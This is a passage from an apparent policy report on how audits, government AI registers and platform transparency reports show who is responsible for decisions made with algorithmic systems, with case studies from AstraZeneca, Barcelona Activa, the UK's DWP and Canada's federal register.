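Mapping also yields most of the reasons for decisions, because the auditors interview people close to the development. They might ask whether the team cared more about avoiding false alarms or missed cases. With the child abuse tool, a false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead. Raji and colleagues regard this as a question about values, and any answer to it states the values of the organisation, the team or even the individual engineer. A threshold always implies some answer, as the calculation for the benefits office showed, and auditors can use interviews to find out whether anyone chose that answer deliberately. They may also uncover decisions that were sensible separately but harmful together, such as one person's choice of dataset and another's choice of model.

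In the third stage, artifact collection, the auditors gather the documents that the team should have produced. These include model cards, which describe how developers built a model and how well it works for different groups, and datasheets, which describe where a dataset came from. In the photo booth example, 78% of the faces in the dataset belong to people aged 45 or under. The auditors would find this imbalance in the datasheet and use the stakeholder map to see whom to ask about it.

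Documents are often scattered across teams or missing. Auditors may require the team to write the missing ones, or may write them themselves. This is better than nothing, but a document written for an auditor months after a decision may contain a justification that nobody had thought of at the time.

The fourth stage is testing, in which the auditors try to make the system fail, for example by giving the child abuse model invented profiles to see whether it has learned to associate risk with race or poverty. They combine the likelihood of each failure with its severity and rank the risks as high, medium or low. The results may show that a decision was bad, but they don't help identify who made it.

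In the fifth stage, reflection, the auditors compare the results with the company's principles and agree a plan with the engineers to reduce the risks. The company's leaders can use the plan to help decide whether to launch. In the example, the photo booths go ahead after some changes, while the child abuse tool may be delayed or cancelled. The auditors also compile a "design history file", which should let someone reconstruct the key decisions and events in the product's development. The idea comes from the medical device industry, where manufacturers must document every stage of a product's design.

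Raji and colleagues expect engineers to ask how close to equal a system's performance must be across groups before it is acceptable, but they don't give a figure. Whoever sets the figure for a particular product makes one of the most important decisions about it, so the history file should include that person's name and reasons.

The method would serve the benefits office well only if somebody kept the file up to date, because the threshold changed after the launch. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine and report mainly to colleagues. A claimant would benefit from the names in the file only if the organisation chose to release them or somebody forced it to.

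### Ethics-based auditing and its intervention points

Mökander and colleagues call ethical audits "ethics-based auditing". They hope that more regular and transparent procedures will reveal the chain of causes behind a decision, so that people can identify who should answer for it. To make this possible, an organisation has to divide its policies into tasks for which individuals are accountable.

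The auditor may be an outsider or a special unit inside the organisation but must be independent of the normal chain of command. The auditor verifies the organisation's claims and makes sure there is enough documentation to answer questions from public authorities and the people affected. Managers remain responsible for fixing any problems. They can also choose the principles the organisation is audited against, and the audit will probably be less demanding if they choose weak ones.

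A companion article, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander and Axente, 2021), lists eleven "intervention points" at which an audit could influence a system. More than half concern the organisation in general: its statements of values, codes of conduct, ethics boards, staff training, incentives and channels for reporting concerns. The others are consultation with the people affected, product development, deployment and redesign, periodic audits, and monitoring of outputs.

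It is useful that the list includes incentives. If the head of the fraud unit earned a bonus for every overpayment recovered, whoever designed the bonus would share responsibility for the lower threshold, and an auditor who looked only at the system would miss this. Product development is the point on the list closest to a particular decision, because the auditor should ask there which trade-offs the team made and why, but none of the listed questions is about who made them. The list also omits buying a system, although Mökander and Axente say that no such list could be complete.

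### AstraZeneca

Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed an ethical audit of the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca. The company published ethical principles for AI in November 2020 and commissioned an audit against them a year later. A large professional services firm, whose name remains confidential, conducted the audit. Mökander and Floridi observed the company for 12 months, sat in on meetings and interviewed 18 people. They disclose as a limitation that AstraZeneca was funding Mökander's doctoral studentship at the time.

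The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours. The auditors reviewed how the company governed AI in general and then examined selected projects in depth. They interviewed managers and developers and read sample documents, but did not test any models or inspect code or data. One employee complained that the discussion was all about assumptions and whether documents were complete, and wondered what it had to do with AI.

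The interviews were well suited to tracing decisions because the auditors asked open questions about how and why teams had built particular systems. Such questions are much more informative than the yes-or-no question about accountability in Canada's assessment. One auditor said the best information came from listening to the answers and asking follow-up questions.

The audit mostly showed who had the authority to decide. AstraZeneca let each business area design its own AI governance within common principles, and a central board reviewed high-risk uses. Managers and developers could judge for themselves whether the principles applied to a system, using a list of examples. This gave them considerable influence, since a project outside the scope of the principles would not reach the board. One manager insisted that his team had no AI projects, only large-scale analysis with standard statistical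 techniques.

The company had no complete inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors depended on the business areas they were examining to help choose projects for in-depth review. They also often could not trace decisions into suppliers' work. When they asked about the data behind one system, an employee replied that he had tried and failed to get access to it and that they would have to ask the external partner. Mökander and Floridi warn that if a company applies stricter rules to its own systems than to those it buys, it may outsource its most sensitive projects.

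Mökander and Floridi focused on the difficulties of carrying out the audit and did not try to measure its effect on AstraZeneca's systems. They do not identify who chose the data or the threshold for any system. The auditors may have found out, but they reported to the company's own decision-makers. A later article, *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (2024), concludes that the outside review gave the company valuable feedback. This is plausible, but three of the article's authors were AstraZeneca employees who had helped to run the programme.

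### A public employment agency in Barcelona

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) had much better data but far less access to people's reasons. Barcelona Activa, the city council's development agency, matches job seekers with employers. Its analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. Galdón-Clavell, from the auditing firm Eticas, examined about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. The audit divided the process into seven stages.

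| Stage | Who decides | What is missing from the records |
|---|---|---|
| Employer submits a vacancy | Employer | Any documented procedure for reviewing its requirements |
| Agency assigns an analyst | Agency | A way to compare analysts' decisions |
| Analyst chooses filters and keywords | Analyst | The keywords |
| Platform searches for candidates | Analyst and TalentClue | Which filters the analyst used; how the platform matches and ranks |
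| Platform returns profiles | TalentClue | Who was left out |
| Analyst draws up a shortlist | Analyst | Reasons for including or rejecting anyone |
| Employer interviews and hires | Employer | Systematic data on the outcome |

Overall, the process looked fair to women, who made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. The difference was not statistically significant, although the agency did not collect hiring outcomes systematically, so the 49.8% figure may be unreliable. Galdón-Clavell did find gaps in the shortlists for some kinds of job. For full-time jobs, 9.00% of women and 11.87% of men were shortlisted. The women's rate was 76% of the men's, and US guidelines treat anything below 80% as a warning sign of discrimination (the "four-fifths rule"). For jobs paying between €15,000 and €24,000, the women's rate was 79% of the men's. There was no significant gap in jobs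 paying less than €15,000.

An audit of overall hiring rates, which is roughly what New York City requires of automated hiring tools, would have missed this disparity. The audit of the whole process located it at the shortlisting stage but could not identify who or what had caused it. The candidates might have differed in qualifications or work history, which the data did not include. TalentClue might have ranked women lower, or analysts might have chosen keywords that favoured men. Galdón-Clavell concludes that the available data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

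The records contained nobody aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Older people might not have registered, or analysts might have filtered them out, since the platform lets users filter by age and sex. Somebody might also have removed them when preparing the data. Each possibility would make a different person answerable, and nobody had kept a record showing what had happened.

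The audit covered the use of the platform, not its design. Neither the agency nor the auditor could see how TalentClue matches candidates or whether the company had tested it for bias. The European Union research project that funded the audit also limited it to bias and fairness. Galdón-Clavell flagged governance as a risk but did not assess it, so the audit does not show who bought a platform on these terms or who decided that analysts need not record their searches.

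Auditors can more easily see whose judgement a system replaces if someone describes the process before the system arrives. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026) does this for recruitment at a large public employer. When the employer hired in large numbers, the recruiting manager took part only at the beginning and the end. An AI tool added to the middle of that process could change the grounds for rejecting candidates without the manager noticing. An auditor with a map of the earlier process could at least ask who used to make those choices.

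### What auditors need to see

The Barcelona and AstraZeneca auditors had almost opposite kinds of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds. With black-box access, auditors can give a system inputs and study its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access lets them inspect and retrain the whole model. Outside-the-box access covers material beyond the model itself, such as documentation, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results.

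*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access. Such access provides concrete evidence about a particular system, works whatever technology is inside, and lets auditors repeat their queries as often as they need to. The results also reflect how the system would behave in practice, provided the developer gives auditors the same version that everyone else uses.

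Casper and colleagues had argued earlier in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the answers without fixing the underlying problem. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' political views. Black-box access only lets the auditor collect examples, while white-box access lets them check whether the model's internal state distinguishes conservative from liberal users at all. If it does not, that is much stronger evidence that the model will not pander in this way.

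Even complete access to a model reveals little about who made it that way. Outside-the-box access, which includes documents and internal test reports, is more useful. Casper and colleagues explain that documents can show why developers preferred one design to another, and that internal test reports can show how they responded to bad results. An auditor could learn that a company knew about a fault and launched the product anyway. In 2021 the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen released such documents, which showed that the company's recommendation system had amplified divisive content and put engagement ahead of users' well-being. Outsiders could have measured the amplification, but they needed the documents to learn what the company knew about it.

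Developers object that auditors might leak trade secrets or the models themselves. Casper and colleagues suggest secure rooms on the developer's premises, remote access that does not let auditors copy the model, and confidentiality agreements like those in financial auditing. The objection is also weaker for evidence of who made a decision. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) divides the information auditors need into structural, procedural, operational and technical. Structural information, which includes internal governance documents, might embarrass the company but poses relatively little security risk. An audit of governance is superficial without it, and the article presents it as the clearest case for unrestricted access.

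Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance for audits of the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models. The first level is the best current practice. At the second, auditors would see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and look at the company as a whole. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and the fourth would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. Audits should cover how the company makes safety decisions, and depending on the level, auditors could see governance records and interview staff. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, so they may benefit if the proposal succeeds.

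They also want auditors to state the assumptions behind a conclusion, and they want the conclusion to lapse when one of those assumptions no longer holds. If an auditor had approved the benefits office's system on the assumption that the threshold was 0.7, the approval would have lapsed when somebody lowered the threshold. The office would then have had to explain the change or do without the approval.

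More access would not have solved the main problem in Barcelona. Galdón-Clavell could not examine the analysts' keywords because nobody had written them down.

### Who pays, who sets the scope and who may publish

An auditor with full access may still have reasons to ask easy questions. In January 2021, the video-interview company HireVue announced the results of an audit by a firm it had hired, O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, and presented the audit as evidence that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. Alex Engler, a policy researcher at the Brookings Institution who had read the report, objected that the audit covered one narrow use of the product and did not examine the facial analysis that critics had attacked. Readers had to accept HireVue's terms before they could download the report.

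Pymetrics, which assessed job applicants through online games, was more open. It paid computer scientists at Northeastern University to audit its software, gave them access to its source code, and agreed that they could publish. They confirmed that its process for building models enforced the four-fifths rule. Critics still had grounds for complaint, because pymetrics employees co-wrote the resulting paper and the audit did not cover whether the games measured anything relevant to the job. The researchers could establish that developers had followed the company's fairness test, but their remit excluded whether the company should have chosen a different test or used games to select people at all.

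Both companies paid their auditors, but only one let independent researchers publish a detailed account, so knowing who paid for an audit is not enough to judge it. The scope can matter more, because whoever sets it decides which choices go unexamined. A good audit report should also name that person or office.

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets much of the scope of audits for very large online platforms and search engines, which must undergo an independent audit every year at their own expense. The auditor's fee must not depend on the result, and in the previous 12 months the auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the matters being audited. The report goes to the European Commission, which can investigate and fine the platform. The platform must also publish the report, but may remove confidential information. Pinterest's 2024 report, cited in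 *Doing Audits Right?* (2025), was published with redactions.

| Audit | Who paid | What limited the scope | Who could read the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca | The company | Its own principles; projects that business areas identified | Its own decision-makers |
| Barcelona Activa | EU research project | Funding terms: bias and fairness only | The public |
| HireVue | The company | One use of the product | Readers who accepted its terms |
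| Pymetrics | The company | Its compliance with the four-fifths rule | The public |
| Digital Services Act | The platform | Duties set by law | The Commission; the public, with possible redactions |

These rules make the Commission a forum in Bovens's sense, which the other four audits lacked, but they don't guarantee good evidence. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024, and how auditors checked the rules on recommendation systems, advertising to children and the use of sensitive data in advertising. The auditors applied inconsistent methods to the same legal duties and often went into little technical depth. The law requires "relevant and sufficient" evidence but leaves auditors considerable discretion over what counts.

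The auditors followed a general assurance standard that grew out of financial auditing. They inspected documents, watched procedures, interviewed managers, obtained confirmation from third parties and repeated some procedures themselves. Solarova and colleagues think these techniques suit stable systems, such as financial accounts, better than algorithms that change and respond to users. They cite a study in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who relied on TikTok's explanations would have attributed those recommendations to the wrong cause.

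Solarova and colleagues recommend that auditors also simulate users and analyse what the platform shows them. This would produce better evidence of whether a platform breaks the rules, for example by targeting children with personalised advertising, but it would not show who configured or approved the advertising system. Interviews with managers are more likely to reveal that, so simulation would be most useful as an addition to older methods such as interviews.

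A formally independent auditor can still come to depend on the company it examines, a risk known as "audit capture". Solarova and colleagues mention rotating audit firms and publicly funded auditors as possible remedies. The DSA already prevents a firm from auditing the same platform for more than ten consecutive years, but that is long enough for the platform to become a valuable client. Brundage and colleagues also suggest standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They consider it urgent to explore other ways of paying auditors.

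### The case for commissioned audits, and "audit washing"

Commissioning an audit can benefit both the company and the public. An invited auditor can interview the engineers, which an outsider with a login to the product cannot do, and can start before launch, when it is cheaper to change the design. Mökander and Floridi cite an estimate that fixing a software fault during testing can cost up to 15 times as much as fixing it during design. Preparing for an audit can also change an organisation. At AstraZeneca, the prospect of the audit led managers to discuss the ethical principles with their teams, and business areas to set up ways of showing that they were following them. An organisation that has never decided who is responsible for a threshold may have to decide before the auditors arrive.

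Critics call it "audit washing" when a company uses a narrow or weak audit to look accountable. Raji and colleagues likewise warned internal auditors against becoming part of an organisation's reputation management. The charge is fairest when a company chooses the questions, controls the report and then advertises a conclusion broader than the evidence supports, as Engler accused HireVue of doing. It applies less to AstraZeneca, whose audit was meant for its own managers, though even a thorough private audit can do little for outsiders.

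Mökander and colleagues suggest that auditors and system owners should both lose their licences when a system fails. This would give auditors a strong reason to be careful, but it assumes that they need a licence, and in most places anyone can offer to audit an AI system.

### New rules in the United States

The largest American AI developers will soon have outside auditors. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments dated 29 September 2026, AI companies agreed to monitor risks, establish internal controls and have outsiders assess whether the controls work. In December 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire these auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their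 auditors before they know exactly what the auditors must check.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a demanding auditor and another the firm that helped design its controls, and both would have kept their promise. Desai runs Schellman, which sells assessments of this kind and would probably gain from stricter qualifications, but the criticism is reasonable. The accord does assign oversight of the findings and the company's response to an independent committee of each company's board. That committee could ask which executive had accepted a risk, but it would still be part of the company, and the public might never learn the answer.

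Three states have passed laws on third-party audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The Coalition campaigns for such laws and helped draft the one in Illinois. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a system for licensing auditors. One California law orders a state agency to convene working groups on standards, and another creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering audits. These measures address the gap Desai describes by controlling who may call themselves an auditor.

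Illinois requires developers of frontier models to have an independent audit every year, and its law contains rules on the auditors' access, how long the results must be kept and how they are published. Developers must also publish a framework that covers their internal governance and how they handle catastrophic risks. If a company's framework identifies the position responsible for approving a model's release, an auditor could check whether the person in that position approved it and what evidence they had seen.

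## What do public registers of government AI say about who is responsible?

Audits cover few systems, and outsiders often can't read the results. A government register is a cheaper way to inform them. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is one of the more detailed formats for register entries. The government introduced it in November 2021 and made it compulsory for central departments in February 2024. By May 2025 the UK register held 59 records, 53 of them less than a year old, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025).

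The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires departments to publish a record for any "algorithmic tool" that significantly influences decisions affecting the public, or that deals with the public directly, once the tool is in use or on trial. Scoring and sorting cases both count as influence, so the invented benefits office would need a record for its fraud model. It would not need one for a model that forecast demand to plan staffing, because that model makes no decisions about individuals. Yet the staffing budget may determine how many claimants the office investigates. Police forces are also outside the mandate, and had submitted only two records when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology answered an information request (DSIT's *Response*).

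### How an entry is built

A record has two tiers. Tier 1 is a short summary for the general public, with the tool's name, a plain description and a contact email. Tier 2 is for journalists, researchers, campaigners and other public bodies, and contains nearly all of the record's information about responsibility.

Its first fields are for the organisation, the team and the senior responsible owner, who is the post-holder answerable for the tool. If a supplier was involved, the department gives the company's name and registration number, its role, how it won the contract and its access to government data. If several companies contributed, the department should ideally explain which company was responsible for each part.

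In other fields, the department describes where the tool fits into the wider decision process, what information it gives staff, what people decide and when they can review its output, how often staff use it, what training they need and how members of the public can appeal. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard v2.1* (2021) made the fields for the owner and training compulsory, and those for appeals and the alternatives considered optional. Departments should now complete every section.

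The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), which guides people filling in transparency records, includes a fictional record for a tool that allocates secondary school places. The supplier built the tool and configured it with the council's education experts. The admissions team checks the results, a director approves them, officers can override them, and parents have two weeks to appeal. The senior responsible owner is the head of the education division. A parent could learn a lot from this about whom to approach. Under the record's fairness threshold, the council reconfigures the model if a measure of equal treatment by sex and religion falls to 0.85 or below, but even this official example does not identify who chose that figure.

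### Job titles, exemptions and who fills in the form

The owner field is for a "role title", not a name. Under the scope policy, records should describe tools rather than people, so departments should not need to withhold anything as personal data. For the contact email, the guidance recommends a team address, which still works after someone leaves and makes targeted phishing less likely. The same reasons probably justify using a job title for the owner. A title identifies which office to approach today, but not who held the post when somebody set a threshold three years ago.

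A job title also doesn't show what the owner has to answer for. On major government projects, the same title comes with a definite duty. In a 2020 letter appointing one such owner, the UK government explained that parliamentary committees could call the official to account for carrying out the project, while the minister would answer for the policy. Bovens's definition of accountability requires a body to which the owner must answer, but an ATRS record has no field for naming that body.

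The owner does not have to write the record. Each department has a single point of contact who finds the tools that qualify. A "lead" for each record gathers information from the operational staff, data scientists and any supplier. Once they have the information, most teams need three to five hours to write the record. Legal, communications and senior staff may then have to clear it. The lead needs access to the relevant people, but a busy lead could easily describe the tool accurately without finding out who made the choices behind it.

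Departments can withhold information that is exempt from release under the Freedom of Information Act, such as details that would endanger national security or help people cheat a fraud check. Under the policy, they should give a vaguer answer rather than leave a field empty, and withhold a whole record only in rare cases. They should also avoid applying the exemption for commercial secrets too broadly, since companies that sell tools for use on the public should expect some openness.

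### A record for a fraud model

People who claim Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to flag requests that may be fraudulent. The department was slow to discuss the model. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*, a minister said there were "no plans to publish details". In the Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments*, the legal director of a charity complained that the department had refused many information requests about automation. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the ATRS record published in December 2025, was therefore a real improvement.

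According to the record, the model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. The system sends high-risk requests to an employee, mixed with a randomly chosen control group, and the employee approves or declines each one. The employee does not see a risk rating or know whether the model picked the case, which is a sensible precaution because it prevents them from deferring to the score.

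| Decision point | What the record shows | Whom it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | Prevent fraud in advances | Nobody |
| Buying or building | No third party involved | The team, but not who approved the model |
| Choosing data and target | Outcomes of past advances; datasets withheld | Nobody |
| Setting the threshold | Some requests are "high risk"; no figure | Nobody |
| Fitting the output into a procedure | Staff review high-risk and control cases without a score | Nobody |
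| Acting on a case | Approve or decline the request | A DWP employee |
| Hearing an appeal | The usual appeal, with no separate process for the model | No office |
| Changing or stopping the system | Retrain if performance falls or disparities appear | "The Department" |

The senior responsible owner is the head of the Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service, the team that runs the model. That official is presumably responsible for most of the decisions in the table, but might have inherited any of them. The record clearly attributes only the last decision before payment to a person.

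DWP's record is not entirely clear about who approves payments. DWP writes that people make all payment decisions and that there is no automated decision-making. But the performance field compares the model's referrals with requests "approved automatically". If the phrase means what it appears to mean, an employee decides the cases the model refers, and software approves at least some of the others. The threshold then determines which claimants wait for an employee. For those whom the employee approves, the median delay is one day longer.

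The threshold is also hard to judge from the figures, because DWP does not give the rate at which staff find fraud in randomly selected cases. The model is "around 3 times more effective" at finding fraud risk than random selection. If staff found fraud in 5% of random cases, this would suggest fraud in about 15% of flagged cases, and the other 85% of people flagged would have been delayed for no good reason. If the random rate were 20%, that share would fall to about 40%.

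DWP withheld 17 fields under the exemption for law enforcement. It has a good reason to hide the characteristics that make a request look suspicious, since fraudsters could avoid them. It has less reason to hide how often the model is used, because it reports elsewhere in the record that it paid 1.4 million advances in 2024/25, and Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* puts the number of people profiled in a year at about one million. DWP also withheld the model's name, which it gives at the top of the page. The form has no field for the job title of whoever approved the threshold, although publishing it would not help a fraudster.

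Some of the other answers are careless. DWP entered "N/A" for required training, although an employee must decide whether someone short of money gets an advance. Under "risks and mitigations", it repeated its conclusion that there are minimal concerns, without listing a risk. In a separate fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP reaches the same conclusion but decides to retrain the model because of statistical disparities between groups. Readers can find this decision to keep and change the system, and the reasons for it, through the record.

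DWP can publish a more informative record when it isn't worried about fraud. Its *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a model that checks about two million messages from claimants a month and flags those that may indicate a risk of harm, so that staff can answer them sooner. The model flags any message whose score exceeds "the chosen threshold". At that threshold in 2024, about 15% of flagged messages were urgent, and the model caught about 80% of all urgent messages. The record does not show who chose the threshold. Whoever chose it evidently preferred false alarms to missed emergencies, which seems right when staff read all the messages anyway.

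According to the same record, the model learned which messages were urgent from examples flagged by experienced staff, who had flagged only messages with particular key words. An urgent message without these words could therefore have been labelled as not urgent in the data. An outsider who read this could ask the department why it had accepted those labels.

### Canada's register

In November 2025 the Canadian government published its first federal AI register, which lists 409 systems in 42 departments and agencies. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all of them in *Bureaucratic Silences*. They counted the entries by characteristics such as user, developer and status, and read the descriptions using a framework with three parts: the system itself (including its data and how uncertain its results were), the organisation around it (including resources, training and law), and the discretion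 of the people who used it. They looked for what the entries emphasised and what they left out.

| Feature | Share of the 409 systems |
|---|---|
| Meant for government employees | 86.3% |
| Developed in-house | 43.3% |
| Developed by outside vendors | 38.1% |
| Open source | 6.1% |
| In development | 44% |
| In production | 39% |
| Uses personal information | 21.4% |
| Data practices not specified | 24.4% |

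Each entry in the Canadian register shows which organisation has the system, who developed it and what it is supposed to achieve. The entries show, for example, that Microsoft supplied 46 systems. But the fields that Das and colleagues list do not include a responsible official, even by job title, so the Canadian register is less informative than the British one on this point.

They found that the entries described the tools well but described the work around them poorly. Departments often reported that a system would reduce workloads or backlogs, but rarely explained how staff learned to interpret its output or recognise its mistakes. They were also inconsistent about uncertainty: some called a system a pilot or an experiment, others stressed its accuracy, and many did not mention possible errors. One entry describes a system that checks identity documents automatically "when certain criteria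 are met", but does not explain the criteria.

Fuzzy Search, which the border agency uses to flag high-risk travellers and goods, is the most worrying example. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register, but its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review its flags. Officers may be free to ignore a flag, in which case they decide whether to search, or a flag may make a search compulsory, in which case whoever wrote that rule decides.

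This example also shows that the 86% share of internal tools does not mean that few members of the public are affected. Officers use Fuzzy Search, but travellers bear the consequences. The register also includes the model that staff use to sort Employment Insurance recalculations, and its mistakes can cost claimants money.

On the other hand, many of the internal tools translate documents, help write code or search a legal database, and omitting training and discretion from their entries matters much less. Das and colleagues do not report how many entries omitted each subject, or whether the riskier systems had fuller entries. One researcher did the initial coding, and the others refined it in discussion. This is a normal method for interpreting texts, but it can't show how common the omissions are. The study also covers only the register, and a department with a poor entry may have excellent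 training.

### Chinook

Canada's immigration department uses a tool called Chinook to process applications for visitor visas, study permits and work permits. It has attracted a lot of criticism, but Das and colleagues could not find it in the register. They say it might be listed under another name.

The department says Chinook does not use AI, contains no built-in decision-making algorithms, and neither makes nor recommends decisions, according to the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*. It displays information from the main case management system in a more convenient form. On this view, it does not belong in an AI register. In *Haghshenas v Canada*, a man refused a work permit argued before the Federal Court that the officer had reached the decision with the help of AI, through Chinook. The judge rejected this argument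 because the evidence showed that a visa officer, not software, had made the decision.

The department may well be right about the technology, but a tool that changes what an officer sees, and in what order, can influence decisions without recommending any. The International Bar Association suggests "automated decision support" might be a better description. Somebody designed the display and somebody decided officers should use it, and both choices are decision points even if the software contains no AI. A register limited to AI therefore gives a department a reason to leave them out. Das and colleagues treat this as more than a gap in coverage, because the definition of AI determines which systems anyone has to answer for.

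The British rules are better here because they cover algorithmic tools in general. The Home Office sorts visit visa applications with a system called CARS(V), which a minister told Parliament "does not use AI" (Parallel Parliament, *Visas*, 2024). The department still published an entry for it two months later, one of 14 listed in the UK government's *New records detail how AI helps government make quick, accurate decisions*. But even the British rules might not cover Chinook if it only rearranges information, because their definition requires "complex algorithms".

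### Australia and the Netherlands

In Australia, by contrast, each government agency publishes one transparency statement about its use of AI as a whole, and must designate an "accountable official". The APS AI Tracker's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission*, a page on a website that follows these statements with the help of AI-written summaries, records who has held this role at ASIC, the country's financial regulator. ASIC's accountable official was at first the senior executive leader for data, analytics and AI, who by March 2026 was also the chief AI officer. In September 2026 ASIC split the two roles, making the executive director for digital, data and technology the accountable official and the executive director for markets the chief AI officer.

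ASIC recorded the change, with a date, in a history table. This simple addition is valuable because someone investigating an older decision can find out which post was accountable at the time. But a single official responsible for all of an agency's AI is not closely involved in most decisions about any particular system. ASIC also has an AI board that approves uses and an internal register that lists an accountable owner for each use. The register would be more helpful to an investigator. The public statement lists only general categories, such as "compliance and fraud detection", and ASIC warns that it may not disclose AI used in surveillance and enforcement.

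The extra posts can also make it harder to tell who is responsible. At the Department of Social Services, the chief information officer is the accountable official. In 2026 the department added a chief AI officer and an AI governance committee chaired by the chief operating officer, according to the APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*. If a system there went wrong, a member of the public could reasonably write to any of the three.

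Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first cities to publish algorithm registers, with an entry for each system. The Dutch government followed in December 2022 with a national register, which has fields for human intervention and the system's legal basis. The legal basis is useful because it can lead readers to the minister or legislature that authorised the activity, an earlier step than most other documents cover.

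### What people can do with a register

Das and colleagues conclude that registers risk offering "visibility without contestability", where people can see that a system exists but can't challenge it. The Advances model supports this. A claimant who reads the record learns that DWP scores requests for advances, but not whether the model flagged their own. The employee who declined the request can't tell them, because DWP withholds that information from employees too. The claimant can appeal against the refusal as usual, but has no obvious way to challenge the referral. The UK government had separately promised to ensure that citizens could challenge decisions made with algorithms. The Open Government Partnership, an international body that reviews such promises, found "No Notable Results" from this promise for 2021 to 2023.

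A register has modest uses, though it would be unfair to expect it to do the work of an appeals tribunal. To compile one, a department has to find out which AI systems it has. The auditors at AstraZeneca had to work without such a list. Officials can also use a register to learn from each other's projects or avoid buying the same system twice.

A register can also influence spending. British departments that seek approval for certain high-risk digital projects must explain how they will publish a record, according to the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025). Answering "no" does not automatically lead to rejection, but the department must justify it to someone who can refuse the funding, which is closer to accountability in Bovens's sense than anything in the record itself.

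The register is less reliable as a contact point. The form has a field for an email address, and people could use a working address to ask about questions left unanswered in the record, but DWP entered "N/A" for the urgent messages tool.

Journalists have made good use of the records, but they could not make DWP answer a precise question about one of the models. PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) reported on the record about urgent messages within days. Reporters from the same outlet asked whether the Advances model saved more than it cost, given returns of at most about £1.6 million a year. DWP did not say, and replied that "real people always make the final call" (Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*).

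Official watchdogs have more power, but may rely too much on a published record. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA, 2026), which protects the rights of European citizens living in the UK, examined the Advances model and listed the published record among the assurances it had drawn from other organisations, although DWP had written the record itself. The record shows only that the department completed a form, and its many withheld fields would have been a better reason to ask for the full version than to treat it as an assurance.

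Freedom of information requests are the most promising way to follow up a record, because the record gives the requester the tool's name and the responsible team. But departments withhold fields from the register on the same grounds they use to refuse requests, so someone who asks for the 17 missing answers about the Advances model will probably be refused. It would be more productive to ask for details the form doesn't cover, such as which post approved the current threshold and when. DWP might refuse to name the individual on privacy grounds, but would find it harder to justify withholding the job title.

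## What do companies' transparency reports say about who or what decided?

A government register describes a system in general, so nobody can look up a particular decision in it. By contrast, the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires an online platform to send the user a "statement of reasons" whenever it removes a post, makes the post harder to find or suspends the account behind it. The platform must also file a version without personal data in a public database, which opened in September 2023 for the largest platforms and in February 2024 for others.

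According to the European Commission, 367 platforms filed 3.8 billion statements in one 180-day period, or about 245 a second. The platforms reported 43% of the decisions in these statements as fully automated.

### What a statement of reasons contains

Each statement has up to 35 fields, many of them with a fixed list of answers. The platform records what it restricted, from what date and in which countries, and whether the content broke the law or only the platform's terms and conditions. It also describes the facts it relied on and explains why the content broke the rule. In two required fields, the platform states whether it used automation to detect the content (yes or no) and whether the decision was "fully automated", "partially automated" or "not automated".

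The European Commission's *API and Schema*, a technical guide for platforms, includes a sample entry for a fictional decision. The free-text answers are placeholders, but the other answers show what a reader can expect in a real entry.

| Field | Answer in the sample | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | "The Platform" | Which company acted |
| Restrictions | Access to the content disabled; account suspended | The outcome |
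| Ground | Incompatible with terms and conditions | The company applied its own rule |
| Explanation | Placeholder text | In a real entry, why the content broke the rule |
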